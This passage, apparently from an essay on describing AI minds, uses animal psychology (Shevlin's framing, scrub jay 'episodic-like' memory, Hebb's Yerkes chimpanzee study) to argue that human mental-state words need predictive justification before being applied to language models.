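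Psychologists who study animals often avoid these mistakes. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin points out that these psychologists explain insect behaviour in psychological terms without assuming that insects are conscious. Researchers who found that scrub jays remember what they hid, and where and when they hid it, called this "episodic-like" memory, which leaves open whether the birds relive the event as people do.

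In 1946, the psychologist Donald Hebb reported that staff at the Yerkes laboratories in Florida had spent two years trying to describe the temperaments of their chimpanzees without any human terms. They produced an almost endless list of separate acts in which they could find no order. When they used words for human emotions and attitudes instead, they could quickly describe what each animal was like, and new staff could handle the chimpanzees safely. Chimpanzees are closely related to us, which gives us some reason to expect these words to fit them. That reason doesn't apply to language models, so we need to justify using the words for a model by showing that they help us predict what it will do.
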